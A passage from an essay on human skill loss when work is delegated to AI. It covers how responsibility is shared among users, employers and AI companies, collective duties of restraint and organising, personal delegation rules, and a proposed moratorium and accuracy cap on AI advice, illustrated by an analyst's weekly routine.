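|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effectiveness** | Small share: she can protect her own learning but little else | Medium: she can train juniors and set an example | Large: it sets deadlines and training for all its staff | Large: one default setting reaches millions of people |
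| **Equality** | Should have a say in classroom rules | Should pass on skills that juniors would otherwise miss | Should give juniors time to practise too | Should give free users the same safeguards as paying ones |
| **Desert** | Small: she creates little risk for others | Medium, if she promotes AI or stops teaching | Large, if it demands AI use | Large: it creates both the risks and the benefits |
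| **Need** | Large: she has no earlier skill to fall back on | Small: she already has the skill | Medium: it will need experts later | Small |
| **Ability** | Small, but it grows with teaching | Medium: she knows what the skill consists of | Large: it has money and authority | Large: it controls the design and sees how people use it |

Employers and AI companies bear large shares of the responsibility when it is divided by effectiveness, desert or ability. The student bears a large share only when it is divided by need, which seems harsh because she has the least power to change the situation, even though she has the most to lose.

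Holding individuals responsible is much less harsh if, as Persson and Hedlund claim, responsibility requires matching influence. They imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances but gives it no say over economic activities, and they call this arrangement both immoral and irrational. A university does something similar if it tells students to protect their own thinking but gives them no part in writing its rules on AI. Students' vulnerability is therefore a better reason to give them a say in those rules than to give them more responsibility.

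Giving companies responsibility also gives them influence. Persson and Hedlund warn that assigning most of the responsibility to the most able could worsen an uneven distribution of power. An AI company that decided by itself how much people should rely on its product would have a conflict of interest, so its large share of the responsibility is also a reason for outside rules.

### Organising, and holding back in the meantime

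Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that everyone who can join in public discussion shares responsibility for uncovering problems, discussing them and making sure that someone gets the job of solving them. This responsibility comes first, because people can't divide up a task until somebody notices that it needs doing. Buddeberg also draws on Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops, for the idea that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. This includes the system's victims, though people with more power have more to do.

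Buddeberg concludes that citizens are responsible both as users of AI and as members of the political public. Her article is mostly about injustices such as exploitative working conditions, but she also asks whether doctors who use AI diagnoses could lose their critical judgement, and how people would develop such judgement in the first place.

On this view, the analyst does something useful just by telling her colleagues that she can no longer write the report. But the account includes no way for her to know when she has done enough.

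*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) examines harm that arises when many people act without coordinating, and that is worse than the sum of the wrongs anyone can attribute to their separate acts. In gentrification, for example, no single newcomer prices out the old residents. Kahn doesn't discuss AI, but a profession's loss of skill could fit her description if users' habits, employers' deadlines and product design together caused it.

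She argues that individuals have two duties, though stronger reasons can override either. The main one is to work with others towards an institution, usually a government, that prevents the harm reliably and fairly. People should begin by finding out what others are already doing, because they have to adjust to it. They might then join an existing campaign, put pressure on a government or start a new organisation. The other duty is restraint, which applies when serious harm is close and organising would take too long. This duty ends once good institutions are in place. People then have to follow the rules and make sure the institutions do their job.

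Kahn prefers organising because a government can share the burden more fairly than individuals can. It can also choose one rule where several would work, and assure people that others will follow it. She accepts that governments can abuse these powers, and that reform may be very demanding at first because people with an interest in the old system resist it.

To show who should hold back, Kahn imagines three chemicals that are harmless alone but produce a deadly gas if all three reach a lake. Twenty people plan to release the first, thirty the second and forty the third. Under a rule based on Parfit's work, only the twenty should hold back, since they are the smallest group that could prevent the harm. But if even one of them ignored the rule, six people would die. The twenty could also complain that the other seventy were doing much the same thing. Kahn prefers a rule based on Nefsky's account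 of helping, under which all ninety should hold back while the outcome is still open. She would allow exemptions for people with a strong need, as when a city bans petrol cars from its centre but exempts disabled drivers.

The case for restraint across a whole profession is currently weak, because nobody has shown that a serious loss of skill is close. The case is stronger in an office where only two people can still check the figures. The office could lose that skill within a year, and either person could help prevent it. The office also doesn't need government intervention. Kahn accepts that informal cooperation is enough when a fair solution is obvious and enough people are willing to cooperate.

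### Personal rules for delegating

A user who wants to delegate carefully can start by sorting her tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists features of a task that should affect how people hand it over, including how much harm a mistake would do, how hard the result is to check and whether anyone can undo the effects. An email, for example, is easy to discard until it is sent.

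Sorting tasks only by stakes would be a mistake, because routine work prepares people for the rare case that matters. Tomašev and colleagues describe a paradox of automation, in which machines take over the routine cases and people handle only the hardest ones, without the experience they used to get from the rest. Few of the analyst's reports were important in themselves, but she learned from them what a normal week looks like. She should also ask which skill a task maintains and whether anyone will need that skill.

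Sorting takes discipline, and Hila expects people who care mostly about output to do it superficially and often slip back into accepting whatever the AI produces. A fixed rule, such as writing every fourth report by hand, is cruder but probably easier to keep.

The maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives some indirect support for attempting a task before asking AI. Hints did less harm than full answers, though the researchers didn't test attempting first as a separate rule. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) assumes in its economic model that unaided practice and active checking repay a "debt" of work that a person couldn't reproduce or correct herself. Attempting first takes time, so it makes more sense for a student learning algebra than for someone filling in an expense claim.

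Checking protects the people who receive the work, but it is hardest for those who most need to do it. Hila points out that checking takes more effort the less a person knows about the subject. Buddeberg lists what a human supervisor of AI would need, including familiarity with how the system works, an understanding of the moral and legal issues, and freedom from time pressure. An employer who wants someone to sign off on AI work but provides none of these is mainly arranging for that person to take the blame.

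Too much checking can also fail. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who have to approve every small step eventually approve them all without looking. They suggest letting routine tasks through and demanding more thought when the uncertainty or the stakes are high. Experts could also write down their reasons, or list how a decision might go wrong before they approve it.

The case for disclosing AI use rests more on argument than on experiments. If the analyst tells her colleague that an AI drafted the report, he knows to read it more carefully. But colleagues may think less of her. Disclosure could also make delegation look normal and so weaken the expectation that people check. A note such as "I checked the returns figures but not the forecast" partly avoids these problems and is more useful than one that only mentions AI.

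### Work that people do to stay in practice

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving people some tasks that an AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. They admit that this would introduce "minor inefficiencies", and they haven't tested it. The US Federal Aviation Administration made a similar recommendation in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow because it feared that constant use of the autopilot would weaken their handling skills.

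Keeping in practice need not take much time. If the analyst wrote twelve of her fifty reports a year without AI, she would give up 36 of the 150 hours it saves her. Nobody knows whether twelve would be enough to maintain her skills, and the number needed probably differs by skill.

Junior staff need more than occasional practice. Tomašev and colleagues propose software for them that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what she can already do. An AI could give her a template at first and withdraw its help as she improves. They think this would teach her more than watching an AI work.

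This fits the evidence that beginners learn less when AI gives them the answers, but employers would pay for slower work and might lose the employees they trained to competitors. Software that records every junior's weaknesses could also make juniors afraid to attempt difficult work, especially if managers used the records to decide promotions.

### Changing what pays

Personal rules are hard to keep when delegating saves time. In the earlier example, each of the two analysts gained an hour a week by delegating, but because both did it, each ended up an hour a week worse off than if neither had. If they agree to send back any unchecked AI draft, and a returned draft takes more than an hour of the sender's time, both would do better to write their own reports. The agreement is worth having as long as running it takes each of them less than an hour a week.

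**Norms.** Hila uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how the habit of noting what one has checked could spread. At a party where nobody is dancing, one person starts, a second joins because the first is dancing, and others follow once enough people are. Suppose five analysts are willing to note what they have checked once at least zero, one, two, three and four others do so, respectively. All five will end up doing it. But if the second analyst needs to see two others do it first, only the first analyst ever will. A manager could overcome this by requiring the notes for a month.

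Professions can also set formal standards. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that requirements such as a minimum number of years of medical training keep people learning even when AI makes learning less rewarding. In their model, effort then responds less to changes in its reward, which makes knowledge collapse less likely.

However, standards can protect the wrong things. Kallel and El Louadi point out that deciding which knowledge to protect also means deciding whose expertise counts, so today's professions could end up defending their own status. Similarly, a complete ban on AI in the classroom may take up more of students' time without teaching them more, as results from the Massachusetts economics classes suggest. A ban that covers only the exercises students need for practice is easier to defend.

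Workers could negotiate collective agreements that give them time for unaided practice, or that guarantee nobody will lose a promotion for using AI less. Hollywood writers have won limits on AI through their union. Such an agreement would protect workers from falling behind colleagues who delegate more, but not from competition with other firms. Experienced workers might also negotiate terms that protect their own jobs but do little for juniors.

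Hila cites Mancur Olson, who argued that members of large groups have little reason to contribute because each gets only a small part of the benefit, so large groups need some form of compulsion. Elinor Ostrom found that people often cooperate better than Olson expected when they deal with each other repeatedly and can talk. Both points are reasons to start with one office or one class.

**Pooling knowledge.** Public forums, open repositories and professional networks let more people use what each person learns. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this pooling lowers the tipping point below which general knowledge collapses. Kallel and El Louadi prefer pooling to limiting AI because a country or an industry can do it alone, and no company has to make its product worse. They suggest rewarding people who contribute publicly, or giving people free access to AI in return for data or corrections.

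But somebody has to pay for the forums and check the contributions, and the benefits grow slowly with the size of the community. Pooling also doesn't keep anyone in practice, so the analyst could share every interesting figure she finds and still forget how to write the report.

### A moratorium and then a cap

The most drastic proposal is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine that the regulator adds random noise to each recommendation. Precision in their model is the inverse of variance, so more precise advice is more accurate. If the AI's advice has precision *τ* and the noise has precision *κ*, people receive advice of precision *τ′*, where

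1/*τ′* = 1/*τ* + 1/*κ*.

To cut the precision from 10 to 5, for instance, the regulator would add noise of precision 10.

The policy starts with a temporary moratorium on personal advice from AI, so that people put more effort into learning and the stock of general knowledge recovers. Once that stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows AI advice again but permanently caps its precision at the level that is best in the long run.

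The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper says that both phases are necessary "in general", but the paper makes a narrower claim. It derives the policy for the case where the elasticity of effort is above 4, and says that the moratorium is unnecessary if society still has enough general knowledge. If the stock of knowledge is already too low to recover even without AI, a moratorium won't restore it.

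The model also understates the harm a moratorium would do. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so their calculation gives no weight to harm during a moratorium of any finite length, such as a patient getting a wrong diagnosis.

The cap leaves little room for error. In very large communities, the best precision approaches a fixed share of the precision at which knowledge collapses, about 86 percent if the elasticity is 6. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by a fifth would set the cap above the true collapse point. Nobody has measured the elasticity, so a mistake of that size is easy to imagine. If teachers and older experts keep adding knowledge whatever AI does, as Robbins argues, there may be no collapse to prevent.

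Kallel and El Louadi doubt that the policy is politically possible. Companies don't want to degrade their own products, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept a limit. Accuracy has many dimensions, so a cap would be hard to define and even harder to enforce across borders. Kallel and El Louadi think limits within particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, are more realistic.

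AI tutors that give hints are also a less harmful way to preserve effort, because they make pupils think without telling them anything false. Developers already sell such tools, so they are sometimes willing to make AI less convenient when customers see the benefit. The evidence so far supports testing designs like these, along with norms and better pooling, well before considering a general cap on accuracy.

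### The analyst's week

After the outage, the analyst can't write the report at all, so she first has to relearn how. She could work beside a colleague who still knows how. She could also write a new report using figures from a week when she didn't yet use AI, then compare it with the one she wrote at the time. Once she has recovered the skill, an ordinary week might look like this.

| Task | What she might do | Reason |
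|---|---|---|
| **Monday's sales report** | Choose the main figures and write down her explanation, then have AI draft the text and check it against her notes | She needs this judgement to catch mistakes |
| **Every fourth report** | Write it all without AI | It keeps her in practice and shows whether she could cope with another outage |
| **Routine emails and expense claims** | Delegate them and read them before sending | They are easy to check and teach her little |
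| **An odd figure in the returns** | Ask AI for possible causes, then ring the warehouse | The spreadsheet may not contain the answer |
| **The new hire's report** | Let him write a first version before he uses AI, then discuss it with him | He has never learned the skill |
| **Advice on closing a shop** | Ask AI for objections, but make the recommendation herself | A closure is hard to undo and costs people their jobs |

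Suppose her new way of writing the Monday report takes two hours. If she writes three reports that way and one entirely by herself over four weeks, she spends ten hours, compared with sixteen if she wrote them all herself and four if she delegated them all. She saves six hours, half of what full delegation would save.

Her employer has to allow the other six hours, so she should raise this with him, preferably together with her colleagues. They could ask that at least two people always be able to write the report without AI, and that new staff write their own for the first few months. They could also ask managers to judge reports on the accuracy of the figures as well as on speed. Their best argument is the outage, which has already left the retailer without a report one Monday.

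If he refuses, or if she needs those six hours to look after a sick parent, she has a good reason to do less. She can still take five minutes before opening the AI's draft to write down which figures she thinks matter and which one looks wrong. That probably won't preserve the whole skill, but she will notice if she starts to lose it again.
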